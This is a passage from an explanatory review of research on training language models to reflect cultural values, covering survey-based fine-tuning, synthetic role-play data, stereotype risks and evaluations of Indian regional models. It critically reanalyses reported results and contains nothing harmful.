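For Llama and Vicuna, new questions are clearly harder than new countries, probably because a model trained on 46 countries' answers to a question can predict a 47th country's answer reasonably well, but has much less relevant information for a new question. The researchers report this pattern for all seven models, but by this score the three Qwen models barely show it. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen model did best when both the country and the question were new.

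The researchers also ran each test with a randomly chosen wrong country in the prompt. The fine-tuned Llama Instruct model averaged 0.786, compared with 0.823 with the right country and 0.613 before training. Across the seven models, about three-quarters of the average improvement remained when the country was wrong. Some of the random countries will have resembled the right one, so this result understates how much the country matters. Even so, the models seem to have learned mostly how people in general answer surveys.

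Training made the models somewhat more sensitive to the country. Naming the wrong country lowered the average score by about 0.005 before training and 0.026 after it. The paper reports an average drop of 16.7 per cent after training, but its results show no model losing more than 5 per cent. For the Llama model, shuffling the answer options lowered the score slightly more than naming the wrong country did, so its performance depended partly on their order.

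The improvement carried over to a different survey, which is better evidence than an improvement on new questions from the same survey. On Pew questions about the medium-income countries, the Llama model's score rose from 0.613 to 0.755. It picked the most common answer 57 per cent of the time, up from 45 per cent. But the fine-tuned models' answers still differed less between countries than people's answers do.

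### What happens to disagreement within a country?

A developer can also train a model on individual respondents' answers, hoping that simulated people will disagree as much as real ones do. Ziaei (2026), in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, tested this with WVS data from 12 countries. Each prompt described a respondent in about 60 words, including age, sex, country, religion and position on the two Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, and the model had to predict that person's answer. Training used up to 100,000 answers to 15 questions, and the test used 10,000 answers to six other questions.

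One of the models was Tulu 3, an openly documented chat model built from Llama 3.1 70B. Its developers released versions from several stages of training, so it was possible to see at which stage disagreement disappears. In the table, "spread" is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of people's answers, so 1 means the model's answers vary as much as people's. The Western countries are Australia, Germany, Great Britain, the Netherlands and the United States.

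| Stage of training | Correct predictions | Spread, Western countries | Spread, other countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 50.3% | 1.21 | 1.22 |
| + supervised fine-tuning | 51.2% | 0.81 | 0.43 |
| + DPO | 49.7% | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| + DPO on survey answers | 57.9% | 0.76 | 0.33 |

Most of the narrowing in the spread of the model's answers came from ordinary fine-tuning, before the model saw any survey data. Survey training then raised accuracy by eight points and narrowed the spread further, mostly outside the West. For Nigeria, the spread of the final model's answers was only 11 per cent of the spread among people, yet the model predicted 61 per cent of Nigerians' answers correctly, compared with 53 per cent of Americans'. Judged on accuracy alone, the model would seem to represent Nigerians better than Americans.

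Some narrowing is unavoidable, because a 60-word description doesn't determine what a person thinks. Ziaei estimates that the best single guess for each description would keep about 31 per cent of the spread on average. The model fell below that for Nigeria, Ethiopia and Kenya, so it missed differences that the descriptions could have helped it predict. Making the model's word choice more random, up to the usual maximum setting of 1, barely helped.

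Survey training improved the overall match between the model's answers and people's, even though the model's answers became less spread out. The Wasserstein distance between the two fell from 0.69 to 0.55 because the model's typical answers were closer to people's. The size of the gap between Western and other countries also depends on the model, and it was small throughout for the 9-billion-parameter Qwen 3.5.

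One of the six test questions asked whether it is justifiable for a man to beat his wife, on a scale from 1 (never) to 10. The survey-trained model answered 1 for all 1,544 simulated respondents, while the average answer in Kenya was 3.44. GPT-4o, which had no survey training, also always answered 1. Always answering 1 is an error when simulating a survey, though few people would object to a chatbot advising that wife-beating is never justifiable.

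Ziaei also tried to encourage realistic variety by rewarding Qwen 3.5 for each answer in proportion to how many people in the country gave it. This reduced the spread from 0.73 to 0.21, because a model gets the highest average reward by always giving the most common answer. In the 60–30–10 country, doing so earns an average of 0.60, while reproducing the true percentages earns only 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1², or 0.46.

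### Which groups gain?

In *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied groups within Singapore, using answers to 214 questions from the country's 2,012 WVS respondents. They fine-tuned seven small open models to give the most common answer in each of 50 groups, such as Malays, people aged 35 to 44, or Buddhist women. They then tested the models on 48 combinations not used in training, such as Malays aged 35 to 44.

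Accuracy on the new combinations rose from 45 to 62 per cent on average. The best fine-tuned model reached 72 per cent, compared with 57 per cent for GPT-4.1 without fine-tuning. But the questions were the same in training and testing, and the models had already been trained on the answers of Malays and of 35-to-44-year-olds separately. For 49 of the 214 questions, every group had the same most common answer. A model could therefore become much more accurate by memorising Singapore's usual answer to each question. This test is much easier than the one Cao and colleagues used, which had new questions.

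Before training, the models did best on young, male, Chinese and Christian groups. The table shows average results for some of the reported groups. The error is how far the model's answer was from the group's most common answer, as a share of the scale.

| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malay, 35–44 | 38.1% | 56.9% | 0.311 | 0.199 |
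| Malay, 55–64 | 39.7% | 55.2% | 0.313 | 0.215 |
| Chinese, 25–34 | 48.5% | 67.7% | 0.239 | 0.145 |
| Indian Hindu | 44.3% | 66.9% | 0.285 | 0.155 |

Every group listed in the paper's detailed results improved. Indian Hindus gained the most in accuracy, and Malays aged 55 to 64, who started second from the bottom in their category, gained the least.

Tan and colleagues conclude that training widened the inequality in error, but that depends on the measure. They divide the gap between the best and worst groups by the worst group's error. When every group's error falls, the same gap becomes a larger share of the remaining error. Among the groups they break down by age and ethnicity, the relative gap grew from about 26 to 33 per cent, while the absolute gap shrank from 0.081 to 0.070. For accuracy, the relative gap shrank and the absolute gap grew. The groups that started behind mostly stayed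 behind, but these results don't show that training harmed them.

Training a model for particular groups can make it less accurate for others. In *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) asked models to answer as 63 kinds of people in China, Slovakia and the United States, defined by sex, age and education, and say how important God was in their lives. The Polish model Bielik-11B did worst on five American groups. For example, when answering as an American man aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, it chose 5 out of 10 about 90 per cent of the time, while 37 per cent of real respondents in that group chose 10.

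The researchers fine-tuned Bielik on those five groups' most common answers to 236 other WVS questions, none of them about religion. This took 1,180 examples and less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor. On the question about God, the distance between the model's answers and those of the five groups fell by 16.8 per cent, with improvement for every group. The change of topic makes this a fairly demanding test, but the training and test answers came from the same survey and groups, and the result rests on a single question.

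Before training, the model matched China better than any other country. After training, the five groups it matched worst all consisted of elderly Chinese people. The average answer to the question is 6.7 in the United States and 2.8 in China, so one likely explanation is that the model started giving higher answers for everyone. That would make it match Americans better and Chinese people worse, even though the prompt always named the country.

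### Training on values without training on the answers

The Sri Lankan project *LKValues* used a survey only to decide which values to teach. It surveyed 205 volunteers online about 51 candidate values, such as hospitality, modesty and patriotism, and kept the 40 that more than half endorsed. GPT-5-Mini then searched Sri Lankan news from 2009 to 2023 for stories involving one of these values and turned them into about 150,000 short scenarios. Each scenario came with an explanation of how it supported the value, never of how it conflicted with it. Google Translate produced the Sinhala versions.

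The researchers mixed most of these scenarios with 50,000 general Sinhala examples and fine-tuned three open models. Their test has 1,000 items, and in each one the model must choose which of two statements is justifiable. About half come from an existing Sinhala exam benchmark, so the text is mostly independent of the news stories, but the researchers used the same 40 values to build both. The test doesn't compare the models' answers with the survey respondents' answers.

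| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Unusable answers before | Unusable answers after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, all weights trained | 61.0% | 86.3% | 18.2% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, small add-on trained | 64.5% | 73.6% | 13.8% | 1.2% |
| Aya-Expanse-8B, small add-on trained | 73.4% | 56.9% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

Much of the improvement came from learning to answer in the required format. If the scores counted unusable answers as wrong, the smaller Qwen model was right in about 75 per cent of its usable answers before training and 86 per cent after. The larger Qwen model was right in about 75 per cent both times, so its nine-point gain would have come from giving more usable answers rather than from better judgement.

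Gemma-4-31B, a larger general model, scored 95 per cent without any Sri Lankan training. Whether the prompt asked about Sri Lankan or universal values also made little difference. Both results suggest that much of the test measures command of Sinhala and widely shared values such as determination and generosity, and that less of it measures what is distinctive about Sri Lanka.

Researchers can also steer a model towards survey results without changing its weights. Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning*, added ten artificial tokens to the start of each prompt. Each token is a list of numbers that doesn't correspond to any word, and training changes only these numbers. The target was a country's scores on six cultural dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power, from a survey by the social psychologist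 Geert Hofstede.

Those scores can be calculated only after a model has answered the whole questionnaire, so the usual training methods, which need feedback on each answer, don't apply. The researchers instead used a form of trial and error called differential evolution. They started with seven candidate prompts and had the model answer the questionnaire with each. They then combined and altered the prompts, kept those that brought the model's scores closer to the country's, and repeated this for up to 50 rounds.

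The study applied the method to four small models and four countries: Saudi Arabia, the United States, China and India. The error on Hofstede's dimensions fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and country, in one case from 37.1 to 7.7. But the error was measured on the same questions the method had optimised for.

Results on the WVS, an independent test, were mixed. The trained prompts often reduced the error, but ordinary prompts with hand-written cultural examples had a lower error in 9 of the 16 combinations, including all four for Saudi Arabia. Training increased the error on Hofstede's survey in only one case, Mistral 7B for India, and there the match with the WVS improved. So a model can move closer to a country on one values survey without moving closer on another.

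### From survey scores to conversation

Few of these studies tested what survey-trained models write without a list of options to choose from. Tan and colleagues tested this by asking their models to explain their views as members of each group. A judge model compared each response with GPT-4.1's and decided which better reflected the group's actual answer. Training raised the models' win rate by an average of 2.2 percentage points, and several of the individual changes were not statistically significant. The same training raised multiple-choice accuracy by 17 points.

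In *LKValues*, the fine-tuned Aya model wrote the best English explanations of how a scenario reflected a Sri Lankan value, although training had made it worse at judging which statements were justifiable. It had been trained to write explanations of the same kind, and that skill didn't transfer to judging statements.

Masoud and colleagues report a more encouraging result. Three OpenAI models, acting as judges, preferred the responses written with trained prompts in most combinations of model and country, including responses to everyday scenarios. But the test used only 30 questions per country, and no Saudi, Chinese, Indian or American readers checked whether the preferred responses were more appropriate.

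In nearly all of this work, the prompt names the country, language or group during both training and testing, so the model learns to answer as a Singaporean or to predict what Nigerians think. But a person in Lagos who asks how to settle a quarrel with a brother wants advice on what to do. Cao and colleagues say their models are useful only for predicting survey results. The researchers can't say whether the training would make a general assistant less biased.

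A better survey score is therefore good evidence that a model has improved at predicting how a named group answers multiple-choice questions, especially if the questions come from a survey it wasn't trained on. But it is only weak evidence that the model will give that group different advice.

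## Do stories, written norms and simulated conversations teach more than surveys?

A survey can show that Egyptians consider respect important, but not that someone joining a group in Egypt should greet everyone present. Researchers have therefore tried training models on text that shows values in use, such as stories about etiquette and conversations between invented people. This sometimes works better than training on survey answers alone, but the gains vary widely between models and are often small compared with those from a good prompt.

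### Survey answers on their own

In *From Surveys to Narratives*, Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025) first tested how well survey training works. They used the CultureLLM method, which trains on reworded WVS questions, and added Greek to its nine cultures. For each culture, they trained a small add-on and left the model's own weights unchanged.

They tested the results on 68,607 texts using CultureLLM's tasks, such as spotting offensive messages. The table shows F1 scores for three small chat models before and after survey training. F1 combines the share of offensive texts a model catches with the share of texts it calls offensive that really are, and a perfect score is 100.

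| Culture | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 19.1 → 19.5 | 18.0 → 15.5 | 45.4 → 39.3 |
| Bengali | 23.1 → 23.5 | 50.7 → 44.0 | 58.9 → 59.2 |
| Chinese | 30.5 → 32.7 | 20.3 → 24.1 | 25.3 → 25.8 |
| English | 26.6 → 22.4 | 46.3 → 33.9 | 38.3 → 40.4 |
| German | 34.4 → 34.8 | 50.2 → 41.0 | 60.3 → 57.9 |
| Greek | 37.6 → 37.0 | 45.9 → 49.1 | 48.3 → 48.0 |
| Korean | 38.7 → 37.6 | 60.4 → 61.0 | 53.9 → 53.8 |
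| Portuguese | 20.9 → 17.8 | 38.8 → 37.7 | 54.9 → 51.8 |
| Spanish | 39.1 → 25.9 | 27.4 → 37.2 | 45.7 → 51.3 |
| Turkish | 33.0 → 28.8 | 46.4 → 48.8 | 60.4 → 57.5 |
| Average | 30.0 → 28.0 | 40.4 → 39.2 | 49.1 → 48.5 |

All three averages fell slightly, and only the Chinese scores improved in every model. Llama's fall is especially discouraging because training cut its share of unusable answers from 21 to 11 per cent, which should have helped. A version of Llama without chat training did improve, from 23.8 to 27.2.

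Adilazuarda and colleagues also trained a single add-on on the answers from all ten cultures. With the Llama chat model, it scored 34.6 on average, compared with 28.0 for the ten separate add-ons. If each separate add-on had learned something specific to its culture from the survey answers, combining the answers would probably have lowered the score.

### Adding Wikipedia and etiquette stories

The researchers then added two kinds of narrative to the survey data: a Wikipedia article for each culture, such as "Culture of Turkey", and NormAd, the etiquette dataset that Sahu and colleagues used as a test. NormAd contains short stories, rules of thumb and background on each country's customs. In a British story, Elena texts her friend Tom to ask whether it is a good time to visit, and when she arrives she asks whether she should leave by a certain time. The model has to judge whether her behaviour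 is socially acceptable.

Neither source covered the cultures evenly. NormAd had 239 examples for Arabic but only 27 for Korean. The Wikipedia articles for Spanish were about Spain, while the survey answers came from Argentina and Mexico. For Portuguese, the articles were about Portugal and the answers came from Brazil. For English, the articles were about England and the answers came from the United States.

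To measure whether the add-ons kept cultures apart, the researchers tested every add-on on every culture's texts. They divided the score of a culture's own add-on by the best score that any of the ten achieved on that culture's tests, and averaged the results:

C-DIST = (1/n) × Σᵢ (Mᵢᵢ / maxⱼ Mⱼᵢ)

Here n is the number of cultures and Mⱼᵢ is the F1 score of culture j's add-on on culture i's tests. C-DIST is 1 if every culture's own add-on scores highest on that culture's tests. After training on surveys, the Arabic add-on for Llama reached only 42 per cent of the best score on the Arabic tests.

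The next table adds results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge in subjects such as biology and mathematics. For Llama and Qwen, the offensiveness averages after survey training differ slightly from those above because the paper gives two sets of figures.

| Model and training data | C-DIST | Offensiveness (F1) | Factual knowledge (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, prompt only | – | 30.0 | 45.4 |
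| Llama, survey | 0.76 | 29.6 | 42.8 |
| Llama, survey + Wikipedia | 0.78 | 31.2 | 49.0 |
| Llama, survey + NormAd | 0.89 | 40.9 | 50.4 |
| Llama, all three | 0.76 | 38.2 | 52.6 |
| Gemma, prompt only | – | 40.4 | – |
| Gemma, survey | 0.81 | 39.2 | 45.3 |
| Gemma, survey + Wikipedia | 0.80 | 37.3 | 47.1 |
| Gemma, survey + NormAd | 0.83 | 40.0 | 55.2 |
| Gemma, all three | 0.73 | 37.9 | 64.9 |
| Qwen, prompt only | – | 49.1 | – |
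| Qwen, survey | 0.92 | 48.1 | 68.3 |
| Qwen, survey + Wikipedia | 0.90 | 46.0 | 68.2 |
| Qwen, survey + NormAd | 0.94 | 47.7 | 67.5 |
| Qwen, all three | 0.86 | 44.1 | 67.3 |

Adilazuarda and colleagues conclude that survey data alone make cultures look alike and that narratives consistently make the models more distinct. Their results support this for NormAd, which raised C-DIST in all three models, though only by 0.02 in Gemma and Qwen. Wikipedia raised it only in Llama, and combining all three sources didn't raise it in any model. On the offensiveness tests, NormAd helped Llama a lot, but Gemma and Qwen still scored slightly lower than with a prompt and no training.

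Another problem is that C-DIST can rise when the add-ons become more alike, although it is meant to detect differences between them. Ten identical add-ons would get a perfect score, because each would tie for best on its own culture.

The detailed results for Llama suggest this is part of what happened. After survey training, the add-on based on Argentinian and Mexican answers was best on eight of the ten cultures' tests, including the Arabic, German and Turkish ones, probably because it was just better at the task in general. After NormAd was added, only the Spanish add-on was best on its own culture's tests.

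A fairer comparison is between a culture's own add-on and the average of the other nine. After survey training, a culture's own add-on reached 0.76 of the best score, and the others averaged 0.72. With NormAd, these figures rose to 0.88 and 0.80. The gap roughly doubled, from 0.04 to 0.08, so etiquette stories probably made the add-ons more specialised. But the other add-ons also moved closer to the best score, which accounts for about two-thirds of the rise in C-DIST.

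### Does cultural training damage factual knowledge?

Survey training lowered the Llama chat model's MMLU score from 45.4 to 42.8. The effect on the version without chat training depended strongly on the culture. The Turkish add-on lowered that version's score from 35.1 to 19.7, while the Bengali one raised it to 48.7. The study gives no MMLU scores for Gemma or Qwen before training, so we can't tell whether training lowered theirs.

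These swings probably have more to do with how the models answer than with what they know. Gemma scored 8 when trained on NormAd without survey data, below the roughly 25 expected from random guessing among four options, because 83 per cent of its answers were unusable. Adding survey questions, which are also multiple-choice, to the training data eliminated the unusable answers.

Adding narratives to the survey data raised the scores of Llama and Gemma but barely changed Qwen's. Gemma gained the most with all three sources, almost 20 points. Stories about etiquette can't have improved its knowledge of subjects like biology, so the extra text more likely reduced a side effect of training on repetitive survey questions. Developers should check a model's general abilities after cultural training, since a small cultural dataset can disrupt them.

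### Learning from invented conversations

People learn much of their culture by watching others and being told how to behave. In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) tried to imitate this process with synthetic data for China, Germany, the United Kingdom, Mexico and Japan.

The researchers had GPT-4 adapt existing social scenarios to each country, for instance by moving a meeting from a London bar to a teahouse in Suzhou. They also generated new scenarios from written social norms. Each scenario had a setting and two characters with a name, age, sex, occupation and private goal. Two copies of Llama 3.1 70B then played the characters, with instructions describing the country's culture, such as "highly hierarchical" and "moderately collective" for China.

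GPT-4 judged whether each conversation fitted the culture and was well written, then reviewed its own judgements. Only 509 conversations remained from 1,056 scenarios, with totals ranging from 69 for Japan to 143 for the United Kingdom. A model also labelled the intention and, where relevant, the cultural expectation behind each turn.

The researchers trained smaller models to continue the conversation as either character and to explain the intention behind a turn. They tested the models on 44 WVS questions about social values, norms and stereotypes. For each country, the model answered as 1,000 real respondents, using details such as their age, sex, region and job. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's answers and the survey (lower is better) and the share of individual answers the model predicted correctly.

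| Model | Divergence: personal details in prompt | Divergence: only country in prompt | Divergence: after training | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.601 | 0.602 | 0.511 | 31.6% → 39.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.632 | 0.614 | 0.608 | 29.8% → 31.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.608 | 0.626 | 0.593 | 32.8% → 32.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.482 | 0.536 | 0.488 | 44.1% → 43.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.596 | 0.621 | 0.552 | 32.1% → 36.5% |
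| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.575 | 0.585 | 0.532 | 32.7% → 37.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.608 | 0.623 | 0.603 | 32.7% → 33.7% |

Training improved six of the seven models, but only three of them by much. The exception, Qwen 7B, got slightly worse, but even before training it was closer to the survey than any other model was after training. For Llama 3.1 8B, divergence from the survey fell most for Germany, from 0.672 to 0.494, and least for China, from 0.596 to 0.546.

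The experiments with other training data are more informative. Conversations about mathematics reduced Llama's average divergence only to 0.582, so extra training alone doesn't explain most of the gain. Factual conversations based on Wikipedia left it at 0.601, and role-played chats about festivals and dishes raised it to 0.613. These results support the earlier evidence that teaching a model about a culture doesn't also teach it that culture's values.

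Two features of the study make the gain harder to interpret. The descriptions that guided the role-play included each country's position on the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions, which come from the WVS, so the conversations contained hints about the survey used as the test. The reported experiments also don't include training on the wrong country's conversations. Cao and colleagues found that most of the improvement remained when the prompt named the wrong country, and much of the gain here could similarly remain after training on the wrong country's conversations.

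### Debates between invented people

*CulturePark* (Li, Teney and colleagues, 2024) stayed closer to the survey. It used GPT-3.5 to play both Lily, an English-speaking character, and someone from another culture, such as Abdul. The two discussed a question from the WVS or Pew, each prompted to keep to their own culture's typical answer. This turned a short answer such as "strongly agree" into a longer exchange with reasons.

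GPT-4 extracted Abdul's opinions from the dialogue. The researchers then removed any that were irrelevant or contradicted the survey answer, and kept only one from each cluster of similar opinions. They produced 41,000 examples from about 4,100 questions and used the examples to train GPT-3.5 models for eight cultures. These models scored higher than GPT-4 for five cultures and nearly as high for the other three on tests of offensive and otherwise unwanted text.

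In a small experiment, 24 people learned about a culture by chatting with either the fine-tuned *CulturePark* models or GPT-4, and then took a test based on Hofstede's survey. Those who used the *CulturePark* models did better for all six cultures, though only two people per culture used each kind of model. Many participants found GPT-4 vague. The *CulturePark* models stated opinions more plainly, which helps with a test about typical national values but could mislead someone about how much people disagree.

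### Does the training data repeat stereotypes?

A model asked to play a German or an Arab draws on its training text about Germans or Arabs, including clichés. Training another model on its output could reinforce the bias the data are meant to correct. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated conversations may contain stereotypes and caricatures.

*CulturePark* provides some direct evidence for this worry. Abdul's opinions contradicted those of Arab respondents unless the prompt included the survey answer. Even with that correction, the data contain sweeping statements such as "The Arabian equates their parents' happiness and satisfaction to their own success". Like CultureLLM, the method also discards disagreement within a culture.

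The problem is subtler in the conversations of Liu and colleagues. In one, a Chinese security guard directs a tourist to a restroom and offers to escort him there. The label attributes his help to the respect for older people customary in Chinese culture, though the guard may simply be doing his job.

The researchers asked two people from each country to check whether such explanations were plausible in conversations that had passed the filter. The German annotators accepted 74 per cent of all the explanations but only 61 per cent of those that referred to culture. Annotators from China, Mexico and Japan also accepted a smaller share of the cultural explanations, while those from the United Kingdom accepted a slightly larger share. The check covered only five conversations per country, but it suggests that the model tends to go wrong when it explains behaviour by nationality. It doesn't show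 whether the trained models stereotype people more in conversation.

Good filtering is usually said to solve much of the problem of stereotypes in simulated conversations. Training reduced Llama's divergence from 0.601 to 0.564 without filtering and to 0.511 with it. But GPT-4, which did the filtering, also removed repetitive and badly written conversations, so the improvement may not come from removing stereotypes. In *CulturePark*, checking the data and removing duplicates raised the average score on Arabic tests from 0.451 to 0.514, but on Portuguese tests only from 0.594 to 0.603.

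In *CAReDiO*, Yao, Yi and colleagues (2025, revised March 2026) argue that good training examples should be representative, meaning central to a culture, and distinctive, meaning different from what other cultures would say. In their method, a model writes several responses to a question, scores them on both criteria and keeps the best. It then rewrites the question to bring out better responses, and repeats the process.

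For representativeness, a model plays 21 raters from the culture, including ordinary people, cultural experts and researchers. Each estimates how likely the question is to concern that culture, first alone and then together with the response. The score is the average of:

ln P(culture | question, response) − ln P(culture | question)

A response that raises a rater's estimate from 20 to 60 per cent scores ln 3, or about 1.1. To encourage distinctiveness, the model also writes responses for other cultures, and the method favours a response that resembles the target culture's responses more than those written for the other cultures.

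The researchers applied the method to 15 cultures. The table shows average scores out of 100 on five tests covering cultural knowledge, surveys and open-ended responses.

| Method | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 53.2 | 57.8 | 61.1 |
| Role-play prompt | 59.4 | 68.6 | 72.4 |
| Training on *CulturePark* data | 56.6 | 68.7 | – |
| Training on human-made cultural datasets | 60.4 | 66.6 | – |
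| Training on *CAReDiO* data | 62.5 | 70.0 | 73.4 |

*CAReDiO* has the highest average for each model, but a role-play prompt achieves most of the gain without training. For Qwen, about two-thirds of *CAReDiO*'s lead over the prompt came from one test, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro rated responses to questions from the PRISM dataset. On the two surveys, the lead was less than half a point.

Both selection criteria raised Qwen's scores. On four of the tests, it averaged 58.1 with the role-play prompt, 58.5 after training on data chosen only for distinctiveness, 59.4 on data chosen only for representativeness, and 61.8 on data chosen for both. Native annotators from the United States, China, Japan and Poland also preferred the resulting responses to those from the other methods. Their preference is the best evidence for the reply, since they come from the cultures concerned.

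The method doesn't test for stereotypes and could favour them. A response scores well if it makes the culture easy to recognise and differs from other cultures' responses, and many clichés do both. The annotators rated how well a response matched their culture's consensus, so they could have rated familiar clichés highly too. The simulated raters are also less independent than they look. When GPT-5 played seven different people for the United States, their average agreement was 0.86. Taking the consensus of several roles improved accuracy on survey questions, but it can't correct a mistake that all the roles share.

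Some of the distinctiveness seems to be real. Yao and colleagues trained models for China, Japan and South Korea and compared them with Pew survey answers from those countries. On average, the models matched their own country's answers 5.3 percentage points better than those of the other two. For models trained on *CulturePark* data, the difference was 2.4 points. A model that had learned only clichés would be less likely to improve on this test, because the answers came from real respondents.

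Letting people choose between responses is a more direct way to avoid a model's clichés. *CARE* (2025) trains models on such human preferences in several languages. This raised the average score of Swallow-7B, a model adapted to Japanese, from 3.41 to 3.81. Four of its five component scores rose, and one fell from 4.43 to 4.00. The synthetic methods were evaluated on different tests, so the results can't be compared directly, but *CARE* doesn't rely on a model to decide what is typical of a culture.

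## Do regional and national models reflect the people they are built for?

Some companies, universities and governments build a whole model for one country, language or region, rather than only adding cultural data to an existing one. They often present these models as serving a culture as well as a language. The makers of Nanda, a Hindi model from 2025, promised to "usher in a culturally-aware AI era". Regional models usually handle the local language well, and some answer questions about the place more accurately than global models do. There is much less evidence that their answers reflect the values of the people who live there.

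### From scratch or from an existing model

A developer can pretrain a regional model from scratch, which gives them control over all of its training data. But pretraining is expensive, and few languages have nearly as much text as English. It is cheaper to train an existing global model further on local text, example answers in the local language, or both.

A model adapted from an existing one may keep the original's values, because further training changes a model only as much as needed to fit the new examples. If a developer trains a model on English instructions and answers translated into Hindi, the translated answers express the same views as the English ones. The model's Hindi improves, but its advice about marriage or religion will probably change little.

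*Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the technical reports of Indian models and found that almost all relied on fine-tuning data that was either translated from English or tiny compared with the Western text used in pretraining. The Hindi models Nanda, Airavata and Gajendra, for example, used machine translations of English instructions and only a little original Hindi, such as 6,000 how-to articles. The researchers suspect that this imbalance explains why Indian models keep Western values, which would fit the general shortage of cultural content in data used after pretraining. They didn't test the idea by training models on different mixtures of data.

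Training a model from scratch doesn't guarantee local values either. Agarwal and colleagues think that the Indian company Krutrim pretrained its Krutrim-2 model from scratch, yet the model leaned towards American opinion about as much as the most American-leaning of the adapted models. *Identity-Aware Large Language Models require Cultural Reasoning* (Plum, Lutgen and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar result from Naous and colleagues, who found that even models focused on Arabic favoured Western names and settings when writing in Arabic, and traced this to common sources of training text.

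Developers rarely check whether regional models reflect the people they are built for. According to Agarwal and colleagues, they judge these models mainly on language tasks such as classification and summarisation. This is true even of Nanda and the Arabic model Jais, whose promotion emphasises culture. A model that does well on such tasks could summarise a Hindi newspaper and still give advice that makes no sense to the newspaper's readers.

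### Whose opinions do Indian models express?

Agarwal and colleagues compared six "Indic" models, built for Indian languages and users, with six global ones. The Indic models were Sarvam-M, Nanda, Krutrim-2, Airavata, Aryabhatta and Gajendra, which have 7 to 24 billion parameters. The global models were GPT-4o and five open models similar in size to the Indic ones, including those that four Indic models were adapted from.

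The researchers first placed the models on the Inglehart–Welzel map by asking each model ten WVS questions 100 times. No model landed in India's quarter of the map. With the default English prompts, the United States was closer to India on the map than any Indic model was.

This finding doesn't hold for every prompt. The alternative prompts told the model that it was an average person in India or asked the questions in Hindi, and under some of them Sarvam-M came closer to India than the United States is. But Mistral 3.1, the French-made model from which Sarvam-M was adapted, was closer still, so the adaptation doesn't explain the result. Telling models to answer as an average Indian moved the global models about 20 per cent closer to India on average, but the Indic models only 6 per cent.

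The second test is more informative than the first, which relied on only ten questions and two averages. It used 94 questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which Indians and Americans differ. The similarity score was 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, so identical answers would score 1. Indians' and Americans' answers had a similarity of 0.48. The table compares the four adapted models with their originals and includes results from the tests of knowledge and etiquette described below.

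| Original → Indic model | Similarity to Indian opinion | Similarity to American opinion | Indian cultural knowledge | Indian etiquette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M 24B | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 | 81% → 79% | 61% → 35% |
| Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta 8B | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 | 50% → 53% | 48% → 38% |
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata 7B | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 | 57% → 52% | 36% → 36% |
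| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra 7B | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 | 57% → 45% | 36% → 37% |

All four Indic models were closer to Indian opinion than the models they were built from. Agarwal and colleagues barely mention this in their conclusions and focus instead on whether each model is closer to Indian or American opinion. By that measure, Sarvam-M, Krutrim-2 and Nanda leaned significantly towards American opinion, and the other three were roughly neutral. Sarvam-M's lean was 22 per cent of the largest possible, slightly more than Mistral's.

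The claim about American respondents also fails on this test. Nanda, Aryabhatta, Airavata and Gajendra all scored between 0.54 and 0.61 for similarity to Indian opinion, while Americans scored 0.48. The researchers had picked questions on which the two countries disagree, so Americans are an unusually poor guide to Indian opinion here.

However, the higher scores may not mean that the models learned what Indians think, because less decisive answers can also look like a move towards India. For example, one question was whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. Among Indians, 30 per cent said "very good", 17 per cent said "very bad" and 19 per cent refused to answer, while 63 per cent of Americans said "very bad". A model that gave all five options (including refusal) the same probability would score about 0.86 with Indians and 0.53 with Americans, using logarithms to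 base 2.

This may be what happened with Airavata. It scored 0.58 when compared with Indian opinion under all four kinds of prompt, and it did little better than guessing on the etiquette test, even with extra help. Sarvam-M has the opposite problem. When asked about military rule, it gave the answer "very bad" a probability of 98 per cent, which made it more one-sided than the public of either country.

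Prompts did little to shift the Indic models towards India. Asking in Hindi worked best, but it changed the average lean by only 6 per cent of the largest possible. Hindi prompts gave Aryabhatta and Gajendra a small but statistically significant lean towards India.

### Knowledge, etiquette and writing

The researchers tested knowledge with 46 multiple-choice questions about India, such as which god Hindus worship in the form of a monkey. Three of the four adapted models did worse than their originals. Gajendra fell by 12 points, but the changes for Sarvam-M and Aryabhatta amounted to only about one question each. The paper reports these changes as statistically significant, apparently because it counts 120 repetitions of each question as separate evidence. Repeating the questions gives a more precise score on those 46, but it doesn't show how a model would do on other questions about India.

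Every model, Indic or global, did better on 20 similar questions about the United States. Those questions may have been easier, so the comparison with the original models is more useful than the comparison between countries.

The etiquette test used 29 Indian scenarios from NormAd. In one, Emily passes the salt with only her left hand at a gathering in India, and the model has to say whether this is acceptable. Mistral correctly answered no, while Sarvam-M consistently answered yes. When the scenarios gave the country but no other hint, Mistral was right 61 per cent of the time and Sarvam-M 35 per cent, about the same as guessing among three options.

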